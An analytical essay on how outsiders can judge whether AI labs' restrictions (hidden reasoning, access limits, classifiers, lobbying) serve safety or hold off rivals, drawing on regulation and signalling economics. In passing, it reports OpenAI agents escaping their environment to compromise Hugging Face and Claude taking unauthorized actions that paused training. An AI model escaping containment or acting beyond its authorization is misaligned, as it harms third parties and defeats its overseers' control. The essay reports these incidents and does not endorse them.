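# How to tell safety-motivated AI restrictions from competitively motivated ones

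## The question, and the kinds of restriction it covers

Companies that build advanced AI models limit what outsiders may do with those models and what they may know about them. They hide parts of a model's output, turn some customers away, block certain uses, and ask governments to write rules for the whole industry. They usually give safety as the reason. Many of these steps also make business harder for competitors, so customers, regulators and rivals have to judge how much of the stated reason to believe.

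OpenAI has given both safety and competitive reasons for a single decision. In September 2024 it released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Researchers call this writing the model's *chain of thought*. OpenAI decided to show users a model-written summary instead of the raw text. In the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it had weighed user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the raw text for signs of bad behavior. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. Either monitoring or competition alone might have led a company to hide the text, so outsiders can't tell the motive from the decision itself.

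A *restriction* here is any limit that a company places on access to its models, their outputs or information about them, or any legal limit it seeks on the industry. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of ability, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Four kinds of restriction

Some restrictions hide information. The clearest example is hiding a model's chain of thought, which OpenAI continued to do after o1. In mid-2026 it still offered developers only summaries, according to its guide *Reasoning models*. Anthropic does the same with Claude and, in its guide *Thinking*, gives "preventing misuse" as the reason. Labs can also withhold what they know about a model's dangers. They usually publish this information in a *system card* (some companies say model card), a document released with a new model that describes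 its tests, risks and safeguards. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. Such an omission could result from haste as easily as from strategy.

Other restrictions limit who may use a model, or how much. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and cites national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In 2026 it also kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model's abilities had jumped so far, and sold it only to selected organizations that would use it to find and fix software flaws. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of testers focused on cyber defense on September 30, 2026, as Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease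 Gemini 4 Argon*. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

Limits on access can also have ordinary commercial reasons that involve neither safety nor rivals. Willison noted that when o1 launched, OpenAI offered API access to the model only to accounts that had spent at least $1,000. Anthropic announced higher usage limits for Claude together with a deal for more computing capacity, which suggests that the old limits were partly due to a shortage of chips.

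Restrictions on use apply to people who already have access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026 with classifiers, which are programs that scan requests for particular topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists these topics as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and attempts at *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. When a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to a weaker model and the user gets a notice, which is called a *fallback*. Few people asking about dangerous pathogens compete with Anthropic, but people who distill a frontier model or build the infrastructure to train one often do. Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

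Companies also ask for laws. Anthropic supports US export controls on advanced chips because it wants to maintain America's lead in AI. These controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The same company may ask for looser rules elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a submission in which Anthropic urged the US government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI also both proposed that federal agencies learn to assess powerful AI systems quickly. A request counts as a restriction only if it would limit somebody, but the other requests are useful for comparison.

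Different kinds of restriction can serve the same purpose, so sorting them by kind does not separate them by purpose. A lab that wants to stop distillation can hide its model's reasoning, close suspicious accounts, block prompts designed to extract training data, and lobby for controls on the chips needed for distillation. Anthropic does all of these, although its guide mentions only misuse in general, rather than distillation, as the reason for hiding the reasoning.

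### Intention, risk and competition

Arguments about a restriction tend to conflate the company's intention, the restriction's effect on risk, and its effect on competition, as happened in the dispute over Fable 5. The model's safeguard against frontier AI development originally weakened its answers without telling the user. Researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected the reactions. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety has been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior". That argument concerns intention and amounts to a charge of *pretext*, meaning that the stated reason for an act is not the real one.

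Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made a different complaint: Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. This complaint is about effects, so it could be correct even if everyone at Anthropic was sincere. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, and admitted it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its explanation is evidence of what it believed, and weaker evidence that the safeguard reduces risk, but does not address Howard's complaint about competition.

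A self-interested restriction can reduce risk. If a lab blocked help with cyberattacks only to please its corporate clients, the restriction would still keep that help from attackers. Well-intentioned restrictions can also harm competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes labs that avoid close cooperation on safety because they fear antitrust liability. Their fear has some basis, because an agreement among competitors can weaken competition even when its members mean well.

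### What adopting a restriction reveals

Intention is the hardest of the three to observe, and a simple model of the lab's decision helps to show when it can be inferred at all. Suppose that a lab adopts a restriction whenever

wR + G − C > 0.

R is the reduction in risk the lab expects, and w is the dollar value the lab puts on each unit of that reduction. G is the *private gain*, which is the lab's benefit from the restriction apart from any reduction in risk, including from harm to rivals and a better reputation. C is the cost, such as lost sales, engineering time and annoyed customers.

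If a restriction costs $100 million and brings a private gain of $150 million, a lab that cares nothing for safety (w = 0) will adopt it, because it still comes out $50 million ahead. A lab that cares a great deal about safety will adopt it too. An outsider who sees the adoption therefore learns nothing about w, and can't conclude that the lab is cynical. The same is true whenever the private gain, G, exceeds the cost, C.

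If the private gain is instead $40 million and the cost is still $100 million, the indifferent lab would lose $60 million by adopting the restriction, so it does not adopt. A lab that adopts it anyway acts as if the risk reduction were worth at least $60 million to it. Economists call such an act a *costly signal*, because someone without the motive would not find it worth the cost. A lab that refused would likewise show that it valued the risk reduction at no more than $60 million.

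The inference depends on an accurate estimate of G. If the outsider had overlooked $50 million of goodwill from regulators and large customers, the true private gain would be $90 million, and adoption would show only that the lab values the risk reduction at $10 million or more. The calculation also gives only the product wR, not w, so it cannot distinguish a lab that cares moderately about a large danger from one that cares intensely about a small one. A lab may also need both motives to adopt a restriction. If it values the risk reduction at $70 million and expects a private gain of $40 million, it would not pay $100 million for either alone but would for both, so no single motive explains its decision.

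Government pressure also belongs in G. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of its new model Sol at the Trump administration's request, as the Winnipeg Free Press reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI also gave its own reason: the model's abilities had risen sharply and might bring unforeseen risks. But it said Sol did not cross its internal risk threshold. OpenAI probably had a lot to gain from avoiding a fight with the White House, so the episode is weak evidence, in either direction, about how much weight it gives to safety.

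### How far one feature should move the estimate

Outsiders rarely know G and C to within tens of millions of dollars, but they can see features of a restriction, such as whom it binds, how closely it fits the danger, and whether the company exempts itself. A *signature* is an observable feature that is more likely under one motive than under the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives how much a signature should change the probability of each motive.

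Suppose, for simplicity, that every restriction has either a safety motive or a competitive one, and that an observer initially considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that a certain feature appears in 80% of safety-motivated restrictions and 40% of competitive ones. Among 100 restrictions of each type, 120 have the feature, and 80 of those are safety-motivated. Seeing the feature therefore raises the probability of a safety motive from one half to two thirds. In terms of odds, the observer multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by the ratio 80/40 and gets 2 to 1.

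In this example, the absence of the feature is stronger evidence than its presence. Twenty of the safety-motivated restrictions lack it, compared with 60 of the competitive ones, so an observer who looks for the feature and doesn't find it should lower the probability that the restriction is safety-motivated to one quarter.

A feature that is equally common under both motives has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help tell them apart. A lab's claim that a restriction protects the public probably has a ratio close to 1, because the lab has reason to say this whatever its motive.

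Two independent signatures, each with a ratio of 2, would turn even odds into odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. But signatures often share a cause, and multiplying their ratios then overstates the evidence. For example, if a lab has a large policy staff and expects hostile scrutiny, the same staff will write a careful justification in the system card and draft the restriction narrowly, so the two features are not independent evidence.

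The correct ratio for the second feature comes only from restrictions that already show the first. If narrow drafting appears in 90% of the safety-motivated restrictions with a careful justification, and in 75% of the competitive restrictions with one, the ratio is 1.2. The odds then rise from 2:1 to 2.4:1, which gives a probability of about 71%, compared with 80% from naive multiplication. If the two features always appeared together, the second would add no information and the probability would stay at two thirds.

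These dollar amounts and percentages are illustrations, not estimates for any real restriction. They show what an observer would have to know. Anyone who claims that a feature reveals a lab's motive is also making a claim about how often labs with the other motive produce the same feature, and people rarely defend that second claim.

### Three views

People who disagree about these restrictions mostly take one of three positions. The first is that restrictions mainly hold off competitors, in particular by *raising rivals' costs* (gaining market power by making competitors' production more expensive), and that safety is a respectable justification for them. The second is that the labs are mostly sincere about their reasons, and that the sales they give up are the evidence for this. The third is that outsiders cannot judge motives reliably enough to act on them, and should judge a restriction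 by how well it fits the danger and how it affects risk and competition.

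## The case that restrictions mainly hold off rivals

Economists worked out most of this argument decades before AI labs existed, to explain why companies so often ask for rules that bind them. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit, contrary to the common assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public.

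### Why an industry would want rules

Stigler's explanation starts with the government's power to coerce people, which no company has. An industry with political influence could ask for money, but a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it. A rule that keeps new firms out avoids this problem. Stigler's example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. He proposed a general rule that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The US airline regulator, for instance, had not let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

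Voters tolerate this because each of them loses only a little, and learning about the policy would take more effort than the savings would justify. The industry has a lot at stake and follows the policy closely. Later writers called the result *regulatory capture*, meaning that an industry gets regulation to serve its own interest instead of the public's. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

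His most detailed evidence concerns the weight limits that US states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Limits were looser in states where railroads hauled freight over long distances and faced less competition from trucks. They were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks.

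A legislature that only wanted to protect its highways would consider road quality. So the weight limits probably had a real public purpose, and the railroads' interests shaped them as well. The economist Sam Peltzman draws a similar conclusion about regulation in general, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2022). He accepts that some rules do more good than harm, but notes that even these can handicap small firms. For example, large drug companies can much more easily afford to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug works.

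### When a burden on everyone is profitable for one firm

Stigler's theory explains why an established firm would want a barrier against newcomers. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed when the firm can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs as well as its rivals'.

Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells below cost to drive out a competitor. That firm loses money immediately and can only hope to recover it later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to take that loss first. The rivals quickly cut their output, so the price goes up and the large firm profits at once, even if no rival leaves the market. The method can also be cheap. They mention a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals and costs the large firm almost nothing.

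Their model has one dominant firm and a *competitive fringe* of small firms. Each small firm takes the market price as given and expands until making one more unit would cost as much as the unit sells for. The dominant firm serves the remaining customers. If the small firms' costs rise, they offer less at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell its original output at a higher price. It is sure to gain if that price rises by more than its own average cost.

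Suppose an incumbent sells 100 million units a year, and a new safety rule adds $1 to its cost per unit and $4 to its rivals'. If the price then rises by $3, the incumbent earns $2 more on each unit, or $200 million more a year, and adjusting its output can only increase that gain. Its rivals earn $1 less on each unit they still sell, and they sell fewer.

The price rises by $3 rather than the full $4 because some customers buy less. In Salop and Scheffman's model, with the incumbent's output held fixed,

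price rise = k / (1 + d / ((1 − m) × s)).

Here k is the increase in the rivals' cost of making one more unit, and m is the incumbent's market share. The elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of the rivals' supply, s, is the percentage by which their output grows for the same price rise. If the incumbent has half the market and d is one sixth of s, the divisor is 4/3 and the price rises by $3. If customers were nine times as sensitive to price, the divisor would be 4 and the price would rise by only $1, which just covers the incumbent's own extra cost. The strategy therefore works best when customers have no good substitute for the product.

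Salop and Scheffman's model is not enough to determine whether such a rule is bad for society, because it measures welfare by adding up only the gains of customers and companies. By that measure, a rule that raises costs and prices without making the product more attractive is harmful. But AI safety rules are mostly supposed to protect people who neither buy nor sell the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

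Many safety duties cost about the same however large the company is. A $10 million yearly audit takes 0.1% of revenue from a lab that earns $10 billion, and 20% from one that earns $50 million. The audit doesn't raise the cost of serving another customer, so a surviving rival has little reason to raise its price. It harms competition by making some companies close and keeping others from starting. If the small lab had been making a $5 million profit, the audit would leave it with a $5 million loss, and its investors might well give up. The large lab would recover its $10 million by gaining $25 million in sales at a 40% margin.

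### How closely AI fits the model

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026), describe the AI industry in almost the same terms. Their competitive fringe consists of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that these models limit what the frontier labs can charge, because a business can switch providers by changing a software setting. Microsoft plans to make switching easy for its customers. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that its Copilot assistant would run models from OpenAI, Anthropic or any open-weight developer.

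Leads are also short. In November 2026, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) estimated that Anthropic would end up with a lead of less than a month to use for safety research. Distillation can shorten a lead further, because it lets a follower skip much of the leader's work.

Meanwhile, fixed costs keep growing. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Anthropic told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of about $559 million, a 5% margin. It also expected to return to losses later in the year. Investors are betting hundreds of billions of dollars that whoever has the best model will capture most of the value. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt this, and recall that EMI, which invented the CT scanner, needed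 a rescue by 1980 because it had put all its earnings from the machine into staying ahead. A lab with rising costs and thin margins has a strong reason to want anything that protects its prices.

But restrictions on Chinese models probably protect Anthropic less than they seem to. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens (the word fragments labs bill by), while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. Anthropic could not charge 22 times as much if customers saw the two as close substitutes. Part of the gap exists because many businesses want to switch to open models but find them too weak on unfamiliar tasks, according to the newsletter Interconnects. A rule that doubled MiniMax's costs would therefore probably have little effect on the price of Claude.

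OpenAI and Google are presumably the competitors that hold down the price of Claude, and both can easily afford an audit. So the fixed-cost argument applies best to companies that currently have little effect on frontier prices. It becomes stronger if the labs expect some of these companies to catch up. A lab probably gains more from a restriction that stops rivals from copying its model than from one that adds to their paperwork, because copying could turn a cheap model into a close substitute.

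Refusing to sell to a rival can also raise the rival's costs. Salop and Scheffman discuss an antitrust case in which the retailer Broadway-Hale had allegedly persuaded many suppliers not to deal with Klor's, a competing store. But if Anthropic alone turns away a developer, the developer can go to OpenAI and loses only the difference between Claude and the next best model.

### Who makes the accusation

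Vice President JD Vance voiced the best-known version of this suspicion at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The venture investor Kyle Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, quotes him as saying that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, the government should ask whether the regulation would benefit the people or the incumbent. The answer could differ from one rule to the next.

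Harrison went further and called much of the talk about AI safety an attempt to protect incumbents' market positions. He traced each company's stance to its finances. He argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft favor closed models because closed models help them sell computing power, while Meta favors open ones because it mainly wants to improve its own products. These explanations are plausible, but Harrison could have found a financial reason for the opposite stances as well. His firm, Contrary, invests in young companies, so by his own reasoning, his conclusion should be discounted too.

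In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation and asked for a national transparency standard. The libertarian magazine Reason applied the argument to his request. Its article *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* (2025) replied that people should be skeptical whenever the head of an established firm asks for more regulation, because regulation can keep out newcomers and protect profits. The article's evidence is mostly about the total burden. It quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who warned that the leading state proposals included audits, liability and criminal penalties. That would show that state laws are expensive, but the economic argument also requires them to be more expensive for Anthropic's rivals than for Anthropic, and the article doesn't compare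 the two. Its other expert, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, supported national transparency rules, which were part of what Amodei wanted.

Metcalf makes a more general case in a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the paper argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and it describes the harms and injustices that could result. The R Street Institute also warns of capture, and compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who, in a well-known theory, lend moral support to laws that bootleggers profit from. Both arguments are reasons to examine a proposed rule closely, but they don't show how many rules are actually captured.

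### Thompson's version, in which the lab is sincere

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic can pursue its own interests so effectively because it is sincere.

Thompson starts with what a frontier lab needs whether or not it cares about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have together lost tens of billions of dollars on models that others, mostly in China, distill and offer for little or nothing. To avoid becoming a commodity supplier, a lab has to deal directly with users and eventually replace the software they now use. It also needs data from real work to improve its models. Thompson thinks this is a major reason a $200 subscription bought, by one estimate, about $8,000 worth of Claude usage. He also argues that Anthropic wants power, meaning final say over how people build and use advanced AI.

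Anthropic has a safety reason for what it does in each area. When it released Claude Fable 5, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including data from businesses it had promised zero retention. It said it needed the data to catch attempts to bypass its safeguards and would not train on it. Thompson expects Anthropic to train on the data eventually. He also expects it to restrict direct access to its models and steer people toward its own products, again citing safety. He concludes from Fable 5's limits on helping with frontier AI development that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models.

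Thompson thinks these reasons work because Anthropic's staff believe them. People who are convinced that they alone take the danger seriously will tend to think that whatever strengthens their company makes the world safer, so they need no pretext. The belief also helps with hiring, since researchers can build an extremely powerful technology and see themselves as protecting humanity from it. OpenAI, by contrast, was torn between being a research lab and a consumer company, and lost many people to Anthropic. Thompson's closest comparison is Apple, which has always presented its self-serving decisions as good for users, and was often right. He worries more about Anthropic because people can do without a particular phone, while superintelligence could rival the power of states.

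Thompson had made the point more briefly a few days earlier, in an update that Reece (2026) quoted. He said that Anthropic's employees and supporters see a regrettable safety decision where a business analyst sees a decision to cut off would-be competitors. In September he extended the argument to Amodei's call for labs to slow, or "pace", progress at the frontier. Thompson believed safety concerns motivated the call, but added that slower progress would also ease several business problems that rapid progress had created for the labs.

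If Thompson is right, the expected risk reduction and the private gain in the lab's decision overlap. A lab that considers its rivals reckless will count any harm to them as both a commercial benefit and a reduction in risk. Its staff could be sincere about safety and still favor the restrictions that a cynical competitor would choose. Proof of their sincerity would therefore do little to help an outsider decide whether to accept their estimate of the risk.

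Parts of Thompson's argument go beyond the evidence. A company can refuse to help its competitors without believing that they should not exist, and Thompson does not fault Anthropic for refusing. Anthropic also fought the Department of War, a large customer, over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which seems to go against its commercial interest. Thompson attributes this to a desire for control. But if money, data and power all count as self-interest, it's hard to think of a decision that would not serve at least one of them. His forecasts are more useful, because Anthropic could prove them wrong by keeping its models open to outside developers and never training on the retained data.

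### Benefit is not proof of intent

In the worked example, the incumbent gains $200 million a year whether it supported the rule to hurt its rivals or to prevent attacks. The difference in costs can also have an innocent origin. A lab that already pays for testing and security has little to add when the law requires them, while a competitor that skipped them must start from nothing. The $1 and $4 costs might then reflect how careful each company was before the rule existed. Salop and Scheffman treat long-run profit as one element of an intent to monopolize, but they also connect the antitrust offense to injury to competitors and unreasonable conduct.

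The theory also predicts that incumbents will fight many rules. If the rule in the example instead cost the incumbent $4 a unit and its rivals $1, the price would rise by only 75 cents and the incumbent would lose $3.25 on each unit. The incumbent would be expected to lobby hard against such a rule. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI companies often pursue capture by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. A lab's support for or opposition to a single law is therefore no evidence of whether it puts the public first. The test is whether its positions, taken together, follow its costs relative to its rivals'.

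A law's final text can also mislead readers about what large companies wanted. Stigler noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import program, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. If an AI law exempts small developers, the large labs may have asked for the exemption or fought it and lost, and only the position they took before the bargaining shows which.

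With these limits, the view makes predictions that observers can check:

| Evidence | What the view predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in other industries | Incumbents with low compliance costs campaign for safety rules and gain market share | Incumbents campaign for rules that cost them more than their rivals |
| Whom a restriction binds | It falls hardest on likely competitors, and the lab exempts itself | It falls on dangerous uses, whoever the customer is, and on the lab too |
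| Fit with the stated risk | It goes further than the danger requires where this hurts rivals | The lab chooses a less restrictive alternative that leaves rivals unharmed |
| Hidden information | The lab hides what helps others copy its model, even from safety researchers who promise not to copy it | The lab gives outside researchers the hidden material |
| Cost to the lab | The private gain exceeds the cost, and the lab drops the restriction when that changes | The lab keeps a restriction that clearly loses money |
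| Proposed laws | The lab supports laws that burden rivals more and opposes those that burden it more | It supports a law that would mainly burden itself |
| The lab's own records | Staff discuss competitors and margins first, and add the safety reason later | Staff give the same safety reasons in private, before any commercial discussion |

Thompson would expect the lab's private records to contain sincere talk of safety too, so finding it would count against the charge of pretext but not against his version. Evidence against his version would have to come from decisions in which the lab's safety reasoning led it to give up money, data or control that it could have kept.

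## The case that restrictions are sincere and costly

Ben Thompson's account leaves one way to test a lab that believes in its own mission, which is to look for decisions where it chose to give up money or power for safety. The labs say there are many. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also explains why a company that fears AI would want a lead at all. If he is right, many sincere decisions will look selfish.

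### Why a worried lab would want to lead

Amodei thinks the danger from AI depends heavily on who builds it and how, and that a careful company at the frontier can therefore make other companies' models safer too. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The company publishes safety techniques that others can use, and its good practices attract recruits, which pushes rivals to adopt the same practices. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says this works better for a company at the frontier, but admits that being there also speeds up the field.

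Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on a related argument in the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If a lab thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if the lab builds it quickly, but a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does, then by its own estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome.

The same numbers show why such a lab would want to hold rivals back. If it has a 30% chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60%, or 66%. A restriction that slowed rivals and raised the lab's chance to 50% would bring the total to 70%. The lab could sincerely want that four-point gain even if the restriction stopped no criminals, and the lab would also earn more money.

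But if the contest also makes everyone hurry, and this takes five points off each lab's chance of success, the total falls to 65%, slightly worse than before. The argument therefore works only if the lab is more careful than its rivals and its lead doesn't rush them much. Outsiders can hardly check either condition, and the lab has an obvious motive to believe both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the trade is a good one. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and notes Amodei's admission that a company in second place can pull others' standards up.

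Labs also use this reasoning to explain why they don't stop development. Anthropic argued in mid-2026 that a pause by a single company would mainly change who leads, according to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*. So a restriction that protects a lab's lead is very weak evidence of the lab's motive. A decision to give up some of that lead, or to turn away a paying customer, could be stronger evidence.

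### When a sacrifice is evidence

The economist Michael Spence worked out the theory of such evidence in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can see an applicant's diploma but not their ability. In his simplest example, able workers produce 2 units of value and the others produce 1. Education teaches nothing useful, and each unit of it takes an able worker half as much effort as it takes anyone else.

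Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. An able worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, so he gets the diploma. The others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't, and employers can tell from the diploma who is able. This works only if the requirement is between 1 and 2 units, because everyone would get a diploma that took half a unit and nobody would get one that took two and a half.

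A sacrifice is evidence that a lab is sincerely concerned about safety only if the lab's loss, minus any private gain, is more than an indifferent lab would accept but no more than a concerned lab would.

However, a lab benefits when people believe its restrictions are motivated by safety. A delay that costs $300 million will deter a lab that is indifferent to safety only if a reputation for caution is worth less than that in customers and recruits. Such a reputation probably does help companies attract talent and customers, as Delaney, Guest and Williams argued in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024).

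In Spence's model, a diploma works as a signal because it is harder for less able workers to earn. A six-week delay burdens a careless lab about as much as a careful one, so it does little to distinguish them. Letting inspectors in is a better signal, since a lab with something to hide has more to lose from it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. How much that access reveals will depend on whether the evaluators can publish findings the company dislikes.

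Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They distinguished four kinds of costly signal by when the sender pays:

- *Tying hands* means making a public promise that will be expensive to break.
- *Sunk costs* are payments at the outset that the sender can't recover.
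- *Installment costs* are a commitment to keep paying in the future, with no way to offset the payments.
- *Reducible costs* also come at the outset, but later benefits can make up for them.

"Decoding Intentions," a 2023 report co-written by Helen Toner, includes Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, as one of its cases. It counts the revenue Anthropic would later miss as an installment cost. Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the report appeared, so she at least had no commercial reason to flatter Anthropic.

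### The refusal to the Department of War

Anthropic's most expensive refusal was to a customer, the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later asked AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic would not drop its limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to News Times' *AI could soon improve without human intervention, Anthropic says* (2026). The surveillance limit concerned mass surveillance inside the United States. On weapons, Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved.

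The government retaliated in late February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) includes the designation among several reversals in its timeline. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to defense contractors as well as to the Pentagon itself. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar protections.

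Anthropic sued in March, and its executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Later that month Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic therefore could not take on Pentagon contracts while it fought the case, although other agencies could use Claude again.

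Losing the contract alone was a small sacrifice, since its $200 million ceiling was less than 2% of the revenue Anthropic expected in the second quarter of 2026. The designation was a much bigger threat, and Anthropic refused after the Pentagon had warned that refusing might lead to it. The refusal also opened the way for a competitor. A desire to raise rivals' costs can't explain that, so this is the best evidence of a lab accepting losses to keep a restriction.

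Refusing also had benefits that offset some of Anthropic's losses. Claude's app rose to first place among free apps in Apple's US store within days, and Anthropic might have lost staff if it had given in. News Times reported that investors valued the company at $965 billion by June, though demand for its models probably explains most of that. But Anthropic's motives depend on what it expected when it refused. A company hoping for good publicity would have had to weigh it against a hostile government and the loss of billions in sales, so a lab that didn't care about the restrictions would probably have signed.

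The refusal is narrow evidence, however. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defense partnerships. Anthropic was therefore refusing two uses within a business it wanted. This partly answers Thompson, who attributes the refusal to a desire for control, because a company that mainly wanted control would probably have objected to more than two uses. But a lab can be sincere about autonomous weapons and still have motives other than safety for hiding its models' reasoning.

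### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI's best-known pause followed a security incident in August 2026, when its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

A lab indifferent to safety would probably also have paused after its software broke into another firm, because it would have faced possible lawsuits, worried customers and angry regulators, and its engineers would have needed to find the fault. The pause also didn't stop OpenAI from making a lot of progress. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra, and days later it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

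OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote around the same time that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." That is awkward for a company selling a new model, which suggests real concern. But it is only a statement, and the case for sincerity would be much stronger if OpenAI had held back the release because of that concern.

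Anthropic's pause that summer should be discounted in the same way. The company stopped some training after Claude took unauthorized actions (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security, and paused work on new product features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work.

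Such criteria are better evidence than a pause alone, because they tie the pause's length to a result. But Anthropic set the criteria itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and more preventive controls.

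### The November 2026 delay

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a slowdown and said no accident had prompted it. Anthropic had postponed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, it did so because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. The delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

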